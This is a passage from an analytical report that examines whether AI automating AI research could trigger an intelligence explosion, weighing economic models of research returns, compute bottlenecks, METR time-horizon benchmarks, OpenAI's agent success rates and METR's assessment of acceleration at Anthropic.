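| Tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| First ten doublings together | 35 months | 60 months | 121 months |
| All doublings, without end | 46 months | Never finish | Never finish |

Software becomes about a thousand times better after ten doublings, which take three years if λ − β is 0.2 and ten years if it is −0.2. A forecaster who knows only that the difference is between those values can't predict whether there will be an explosion or a slowdown. The 10% shortening in the AI 2027 timelines model that titotal criticized corresponds to a λ − β of about 0.15, although that model tracks the length of tasks AI can do, not software quality.

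No real software becomes infinitely good after 46 months. In the equation, the thirtieth doubling of quality takes about three days, but training a large model takes far longer. This is why Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, pays so much attention to how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. He argues that recent economic models make vertical growth look easier to reach than it is, and that they leave out growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes vertical. That could happen if each new generation took at least a month to build but brought a bigger improvement than the one before.

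Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If λ exceeds β by only 0.02, the doubling times still add up to a finite total, but it is 36 years.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from growth rates, but not their separate values. If software has been improving at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of the work. In that case λ/β equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of effort. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill call this ratio the returns to R&D, which are above 1 when λ is larger than β. If the returns are 2, doubling the effort eventually quadruples software quality.

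80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why 1 is the threshold. If doubling the number of digital researchers at least doubles the quality of the software, the same chips can then do the work of twice as many researchers. Those researchers double the quality again, and the loop continues until something else limits it.

Computer chips have the best-known long record. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), report that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. This sounds like bad news for an intelligence explosion, but over roughly 45 years chip density doubled about 22 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times. The returns were therefore about 5. Chips didn't explode, because a denser chip doesn't do chip research.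 The example shows that ideas can get much harder to find and still leave returns well above the threshold. (Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes Bloom and colleagues' conclusion in any case.)

For AI software, the record is short and the estimates differ. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects several. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods cut the computation needed for initial training to a third each year. Another group found much slower progress for small models than for large ones. In 2026 Ho estimated a tenfold improvement each year when all stages of development were included. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The table shows the returns implied by each combination of software progress and staff growth.

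| Yearly improvement in software | Returns if effort doubles each year | Returns if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these combinations are above 1, which helps explain why people who study the question often lean toward expecting acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges that progress driven by software alone is more likely to accelerate than not. 80,000 Hours says the returns could be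 below 1 but have a good chance of being above it.

As their staff grew, companies were also rapidly buying chips, and researchers used many of them to test ideas. If more chips produced part of the progress, dividing all of it by the growth in staff overstates what extra thinking alone would achieve. Staff counts also include salespeople and lawyers, and estimates of how much computation went into models since 2024 are uncertain. The lower returns in the table deserve more weight than the number of cells showing them would suggest.

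Naam disputes the assumption about λ in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*. Automated research would mean huge numbers of AI agents working in parallel, and he argues that extra agents help much less than models of an explosion assume. In the experiments he reviews, more agents get through a list of problems faster, but their gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop altogether. This is a strong objection if AI research depends on a few very hard problems. It is weaker if research consists mostly of thousands of small improvements that agents can find separately, because more agents would find them faster. Naam admits that the data are thin, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents, suggests that adding agents sometimes helps with hard problems.

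### When experiments set the pace

AI researchers learn what works by training models, and that takes chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released. Nearly all the rest went into experiments and other training runs that never became a product. A million automated researchers could propose more experiments than any human team, but the chips would not run them any faster.

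The explosion in the first table, where λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, assumes that research effort doubles whenever software quality doubles. If effort instead depends equally on thinking and experiments, doubling the thinking alone raises effort by only about 41%. With a fixed supply of chips, the exponent on *A* from better thinking then falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Since 0.3 is less than 0.4, the explosion becomes a slowdown, even though λ and β are unchanged.

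If thinking can't replace experiments at all, effort stops rising once every chip is busy, and each doubling of software quality takes about 1.3 times as long as the last. If the company keeps buying chips, the pace of software improvement eventually depends on how fast its supply of chips grows. The total stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. If that growth continued, then with the values above, software quality would double about every five months, but its improvement would no longer accelerate by itself.

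Aghion, Jones and Jones reached a similar result for invention in general. New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022) explains that growth in their model accelerates without limit only if machines take over the whole process. If people still do an important enough part of the work, growth stays steady.

Those who expect an explosion can reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If training a model to a given standard takes half as many chips, a company can run twice as many experiments. This works if small experiments show what will succeed in large models. But the evidence that software has improved faster for large models than for small ones suggests that some discoveries help only at large scale. In that case, a company that stopped adding chips might gain less and less from its new methods. *The Economics of Recursive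 Self-Improvement* offers another explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because their employers kept buying chips. If so, a company short of chips would look for different methods and might find them.

One attempt to measure how well thinking can replace experiments used changes in the relative prices of staff and chips, but the results were inconclusive. The economists suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labor and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

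Data could also be a bottleneck. Transformer contrasts the views of Davidson, who expects money and better learning methods to overcome a shortage, and Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI. Reed argues that much of the skill needed for AI research exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, he says, collecting the data and learning to use it would take months. He thinks delays like this could lengthen a takeoff by several years. His argument is more persuasive for making chips than for writing training code, where AI companies already employ the experts and can record their work.

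A bottleneck can also loosen. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a loop that runs through software alone from loops in which AI also designs better chips or helps manufacture them. Forethought thinks the widest loop is very likely to accelerate eventually. The nine economists add that more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips. But chip factories take years to build, so these wider loops support a slow takeoff much better than one that takes months.

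### How the nine economists reached their estimate

The best-documented attempt to put current numbers into the model is *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR. In September 2026 he and his colleagues concluded that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, "though they appear to be strengthening".

They break the loop into three links.

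- More research effort improves software. They take software quality and research effort as both tripling each year, so the returns are 1.
- Better software makes AI more capable. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, and estimate that doubling software quality adds about 4.5 points.
- More capable AI adds to research effort. Almost no evidence exists on this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be.

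With returns of 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet that condition, the switch alone would have had to make Anthropic about 15% more productive at research.

To see whether this is happening, the economists compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. Evidence at the time didn't clearly show that AI was helping engineers at all. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. The loop would have needed about a twelvefold gain to sustain itself.

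The authors think even fourfold is very likely too high, and an engineer who works four times faster doesn't make the whole research process four times faster. Both points strengthen their conclusion, but other inputs could reverse it. If software has been improving tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, while research effort triples, the returns are about 2.1 and the required gain over 16 points falls to about 3.2-fold. The engineers' fourfold figure would then be enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the required gain again, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

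The average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose productivity rose from 1 to 1.2 over the first eight points and from 1.2 to 4 over the next eight. The average would still be 9%, but the recent rate would be almost exactly at the threshold. According to the paper, the effect has probably been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

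A second method in the paper gives more reason for caution about an explosion. It estimates how many extra copies of an AI researcher a smarter model is worth. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies. Copies are only one input to research, so this figure has to be multiplied by the share of the research budget that pays for running them. Even at 30%, that share would have to be at least half for the result to reach 15%. No company publishes the share, but the economists think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

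Cunningham and Whitfill, who also worked on the paper, call the calibration "very loose" in METR's July 2026 note, *Economics of recursive self improvement*, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their estimate is some evidence that the loop was too weak until recently, but it can't support a confident forecast for 2027.

### Naam, Garicano and Imas

Naam also thinks the loop is too weak to sustain itself, and estimates that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger. With the engineers' survey, the economists' figures imply that it would need to be about 1.8 times stronger. But the economists also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those gains accrued over the same 16 points, the loop would need to be 3.6 to 7.3 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. A disagreement over how far to trust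 what Anthropic's engineers say about themselves could therefore produce a gap this large.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has sped up but show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog. They also estimate a model of the feedback loop and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

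We would expect costs to rise if companies are buying their progress with chips and staff. METR recently found that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that critics of this finding make a similar point, observing that the company's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its models' abilities.

But whether the price per unit rises depends partly on the unit. On an index like ECI, each extra point takes about 17% more effective computation than the point before, so the cost per point would rise even if research productivity stayed the same. The Moore's law figures also show that acceleration is not ruled out just because ideas get harder to find. To rule it out, Garicano and Imas would need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI adds to research effort. Noahpinion describes the dispute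 in much the same terms and concludes that only time will settle it.

### The case that the loop will soon be strong enough

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI to progress in AI research as it has in mathematics. AI went from unreliable addition to OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes solution in about three years, and he thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence and the ability to connect distant ideas. The results of AI research are also easy to check, so AI can practice it thousands of times. He estimates that an automated researcher working around the clock at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work each week as a person.

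A one-off fiftyfold increase in research effort would matter a great deal even if the feedback loop died out. If effort rose that much overnight in the slowdown case, where λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, progress would become almost five times as fast, and software quality would double in five or six weeks instead of six months. Each later doubling would take longer, and the pace would fall back to its original level after about eleven doublings. By then, only two and a half years later, software would be some 2,000 times better. Sceptics could therefore be right that returns are below 1, and automation could still have large effects.

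The obvious objection is again the limited supply of chips, since 50 times as many ideas would need testing. Patel's comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks, because a computer can check a formal proof with little computing, whereas finding out whether a new design improves large models can take an expensive training run. The nine economists expect the biggest gains from AI in work that takes little computing to check, such as making an existing model run faster. Some of those gains have low limits. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

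AI might therefore cause a spurt of progress that ends when the easy improvements run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low branches. A METR test offers some support for this view. Volunteers had already found 82 improvements that together sped up the training of a small model 33-fold, and METR let six AI models try to speed it up further, with up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that their contributions were small. But people had already made most of the improvements they could find, so the test was hard, and newer models may do better.

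Even a lasting acceleration might stay narrow. The economists' model allows AI to get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at most other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers this a central disagreement in the debate, one he had with Yudkowsky long ago. If a few general abilities account for most of intelligence, an AI that excels at mathematics and code should soon learn everything else. Hanson leans toward the view that intelligence consists of thousands of separate skills, each of which somebody has to develop. Patel's reply, in effect, is that fast AI researchers would also build the training environments for those skills, tens of thousands of times more than exist now.

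### What an equation can and can't add to a story

The equation makes the assumption that determines the dates hard to miss. In a scenario like AI 2027, a reader can argue about spies, committees and Chinese chips without noticing it. With the equation, two people who disagree about an explosion can work out whether they disagree about λ, β, the role of experiments or the last year's gains in productivity, and then look for data on that. The models have already improved the argument in this way, by showing that neither "Ideas are getting harder to find" nor "AI now writes most of the code" is decisive.

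Putting a guess into an equation doesn't make it more accurate, however precise the result looks. Estimates of λ/β assume steady growth, which would end if an explosion began, and they come from years in which people did nearly all the research. If AI systems that do research have different strengths from people, the old ratio may not apply to them. A new way of training models could also change the ratio suddenly, and curves fitted to earlier years wouldn't predict it. *A* doesn't measure danger either, since software could become a thousand times more efficient and remain under human control, or become dangerous after two doublings.

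Better data would narrow the range of estimates. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that no leading AI company systematically reports how much of its research is done by AI, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of its models' improvement comes from AI's ideas.

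## Benchmark trends compared with records of real work

METR publishes the chart that people most often cite as evidence of exponential progress in AI. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* suggests it may be only a slight exaggeration to say that the chart is holding up the global stock market. The chart plots the length of task that each new model can complete, based on prepared tests. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI completes the work their own researchers give it, and these look much less impressive.

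### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR assembled 170 tasks in programming and related fields, and it has since expanded the set to 228. Skilled people attempt the tasks first, and METR takes the average time of those who succeed as the length of the task. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that describes how its success rate falls as tasks get longer:

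chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *b* measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 0.8.

A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, can vary greatly with the rate chosen. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for that model at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and asks for results at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't publish those, and they would be hard to trust. Extending the curve to 99% gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about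 seven seconds, a number that a few faulty tasks could change completely.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

In its 2025 paper, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. For the period since 2024, the estimated doubling time was 109 days, which fell to 89 when METR (2026) revised its set of tasks. The revision raised the implied annual growth from tenfold to seventeenfold, although the models were the same. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. More recently, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable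 Tasks* (2026) gave a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

The longest horizons are the least certain. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration early in 2026 was real. David Rein of METR has publicly stressed how noisy the measurement is, and METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* that the best models had nearly exhausted the task set. The 80% horizons are still well within the set's range, since the figure for Mythos was only about four hours.

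The human times are uncertain too. Witkin complains in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of its own peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to test how much such problems matter. If METR's timings were consistently off by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Counting the people who failed a task would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects all tasks alike doesn't change the trend. Giving the harder tasks to better programmers could change it, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check whether METR did this.

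The relationship between task length and difficulty may also vary along the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both count as tenfold growth. The best models crossed most of this easier range between the releases of GPT-4 and o1, so their later progress is, if anything, more impressive than it looks on the chart. But the uneven scale also means that a forecaster who extends the line to tasks lasting weeks is guessing how hard those tasks will be.

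### What the test tasks leave out

METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. A computer can score them, the instructions are complete, and the agent rarely has to deal with other people or agents, manage a limited budget or live with the consequences of a mistake. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original set, and substantially worse when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) mentions a similar finding from SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects. The projects' maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the test, citing poor code quality and broken conventions.

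METR has started to test messier work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports results from a set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker where a task requires judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

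How much we can learn from the first result depends on how often METR's staff would find a human colleague's design useful. Still, there is good reason to expect this pattern, because companies improve their models by letting them practice and rewarding success. That is easy when a computer can check the answer, but much harder for a decision such as which research direction to pursue, whose results may take months to appear. Progress in programming is therefore weak evidence that models are getting better at deciding what to program.

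### Turning an index into hours

The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models that have taken different benchmarks, without timing people. Epoch AI gives each model one number for ability and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It chooses all these numbers together to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. If two models have never taken the same benchmark, a third model that shares one with each can link them. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

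Epoch can keep adding harder tests to the index as models approach the maximum score on the old ones. But because the index combines benchmark scores, it is weighted toward clean, checkable problems, as the benchmarks are, and a single number can't show that a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at planning.

People convert the index into time horizons with a rule of thumb. Among models that METR has timed, about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At Epoch's measured pace of 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. This is close to METR's own trend, but the agreement is expected and does not independently confirm that trend, because the rule comes from METR's data.

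The rule is most useful for new models that METR hasn't timed, but it is also least reliable for them. If a model scores 15 points above the last one METR measured, its horizon is eight times as long at five points per doubling, but less than six times as long at six points per doubling. Todd applied the method to Anthropic's internal version of the index and estimated that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

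### How often OpenAI's agents finish the job

OpenAI published two reports with the main title *Research acceleration* in autumn 2026. The September report explains how the company judged whether an agent had succeeded. The November update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, has newer figures. Working on their own, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%.

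The rate varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines the figures OpenAI highlighted with others from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

| Kind of work | Completed without help |
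|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference, the running of finished models | 25% |

The length of a task is only a rough guide to how hard it is for AI. Monitoring a training run can take a person hours without being difficult, while a short piece of inference code may have to work with a large system that few people understand. Any average therefore depends heavily on the mix of work.

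For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to review records of past sessions and classify the outcomes. The company sorted tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, without timing anyone, and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If one task in three was uncertain, a 46% success rate among the rest would be compatible with an overall rate anywhere from 31% to 64%. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report needed at least one intervention by a person. Naam notes that OpenAI changed its method for the November update, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

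Even within the November series, the tasks changed from month to month because researchers decided what to delegate. If agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of difficult ones, raising the routine share of delegated tasks from 26% to 72% would lift the overall success rate from 23% to 46%, the increase OpenAI reported, without any improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relay the company's warning that something like this may explain part of the rise.

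Researchers who come to trust their agents may instead give them harder jobs, which lowers the success rate and hides real progress. OpenAI reported in September that staff were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. A shift as extreme as the one in the example seems unlikely in seven months, so the agents have probably improved, but the real improvement could be larger or smaller than the measured one. OpenAI could estimate it more precisely by giving each new model the same sample of old tasks, or by averaging the success rates for each kind of work with fixed weights.

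### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Naam used the company records to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading about AI research. He estimated that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He set the OpenAI figure higher than the company's own data imply to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Time horizons derived from the capabilities index are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times his estimates.

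The two October success rates allow a rough check. If a curve of the kind METR uses passes through 46% in the middle of the shorter band and 35% in the middle of the longer one, it reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. Naam's number is therefore at least plausible, though the match is partly luck, since this curve includes neither his adjustment nor any data on short tasks.

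It is less clear whether comparing that number with a benchmark is fair. METR times people who are skilled but often new to the problem, and Naam accepts that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the system well, a task OpenAI labels as 16 minutes might count as nearly three hours on METR's scale. The full tenfold correction would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 to about 3 and 4.

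Real work also includes requests that no one could fulfil, which test designers try to exclude. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On the October curve, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon by a factor of almost three, but the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.4. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, and he reports that his conclusions hold when he varies it.

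The definitions of success also differ. An agent that needs one short correction from a researcher hasn't finished a task alone, even if the correction took seconds and saved a day's work. On METR's tests, an agent gets complete instructions at the start and can pass with ugly code. Both differences make real work look harder. But researchers presumably keep many of the tasks they expect agents to fail, which makes real work look easier.

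Finally, Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolations. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, as Naam reads it, is four hours, for Mythos, and OpenAI's 16 minutes is a fifteenth of that. (The Forecasting Research Institute cited a lower METR figure for Mythos, just over three hours.) The longer estimates that the index implies for newer models may well be right, but METR hasn't confirmed them. So 33 and 41 are poor measures of how much benchmarks exaggerate. There is much better support for the claim that they exaggerate to some extent, since METR found the same thing when it judged results as a whole.

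As Naam acknowledges, METR and AI 2027 had both expected a gap between time horizons on tests and in real work. A forecaster who accepts his numbers can reply that a constant gap only causes a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam answers that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict.

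OpenAI's March and October figures suggest that this depends on the success rate. The same two-point curves give these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve and widens the gap between the two horizons. If agents had completed 37% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the calculation would put their 80% horizon below ten minutes, even though they would have been more capable. Naam's estimates use more of OpenAI's data, so they are more reliable than these, but growth at 80% alone leaves out most of the improvement.

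The success rate that matters depends on how the AI is used. A researcher who can check results quickly gets plenty of help from an agent that succeeds half the time, because she can discard the failures and try again. An AI that runs a long research project unattended has to get each step right or notice when it hasn't. The slow growth at the 80% success rate is therefore better evidence against AI soon running the research loop without people than against AI greatly speeding up research that people still take part in.

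### From more code to more software

Completing tasks is useful to a company only if it leads to finished products or discoveries. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found that the rate of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code, was 2.09 times the baseline. A pull request may contain a major feature or a corrected typo, so doubling the number doesn't necessarily double the value.

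Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Both numbers are consistent with the simple model of research speed, in which AI makes only a share of the work faster. If writing code is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.3 times as fast. The rest of the work would be design, testing, review and deciding what to build. Other explanations are possible, such as larger releases or extra code that nobody needed, and 180% is the top of a range. Still, the result is a clear reason not to treat lines of code or pull requests as a measure of progress.

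AI companies may turn code into results more easily than ordinary software firms do, because their researchers can use a new internal tool as soon as it works, without preparing it for customers. OpenAI reported that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research output than the amount of code written, though an experiment may produce no new knowledge. The company's computing supply had also grown significantly, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

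Faster work also creates more to check. On 6 October, OpenAI released a large set of AI-written mathematical results, with formal, machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and revised 14 others. Few results in AI research come with a formal proof, so a similar mistake there could go unnoticed until someone repeats the experiment.

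## Measuring AI's effect on AI research from inside the companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers worked inside Anthropic to estimate how much agents speed up the company's research, which task completion rates don't measure. They published their conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the gain. Several forecasters changed their forecast dates within days, although Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

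### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much AI had contributed, and whether anything was likely to prevent further acceleration. According to extracts Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company gave METR scores for unreleased models and data on how efficient its training methods had become and how much computing power it used in each area of training. METR also saw headcounts, records of who was credited with which advances, the volume of code, spending on running AI agents, and surveys in which each team estimated its own uplift from AI.

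METR's researchers interviewed about 15 key staff on a range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring AI's effect on research met with them often, collected data and commented on the analysis. No outsider is known to have had this much access before. But METR relied largely on Anthropic's own specialists to understand the company, so if they had misread a record, METR could easily have repeated the mistake.

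METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One of the co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Mother Jones reports this from METR's own disclosure and adds that METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. None of this shows that the findings are biased, and it is not obvious which direction a bias would take. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and news that its research had doubled in speed could attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

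In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could say that the company had done so and whether a conclusion depended on what was missing. A separate agreement in October gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. It lets Anthropic require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what outside evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

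### A jump or a steeper slope

METR's main public number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company has therefore made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. The interval reflects only the statistical noise in one method of fitting the trend. Eric Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that other reasonable methods widen the range, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

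Part of the result depends on models that Anthropic has not released. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and The Indian Express reports that their training ended between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7. METR gets a higher figure because it adds the newer models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty, but the unreleased models also matter because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single large jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace.

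A jump and a steeper slope lead to different forecasts. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user had Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. On METR's trend line, AECI now rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15. The same points also fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one, or about 25 points a year. If there had been only a jump, Anthropic would now be back at 15 points a year. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, and the difference between 25 and 29 matters much less. However, dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as released ones and may be other versions of them. If so, the chart contains fewer independent results than it seems to.

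METR warns that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later growth look like an acceleration. If the normal pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, a rise of 29 points would be a 1.6-fold acceleration. METR also warns that progress may have sped up less on messier work, which the index doesn't cover. But it also saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and evidence that AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful the models were becoming.

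### How METR credits AI with the gain

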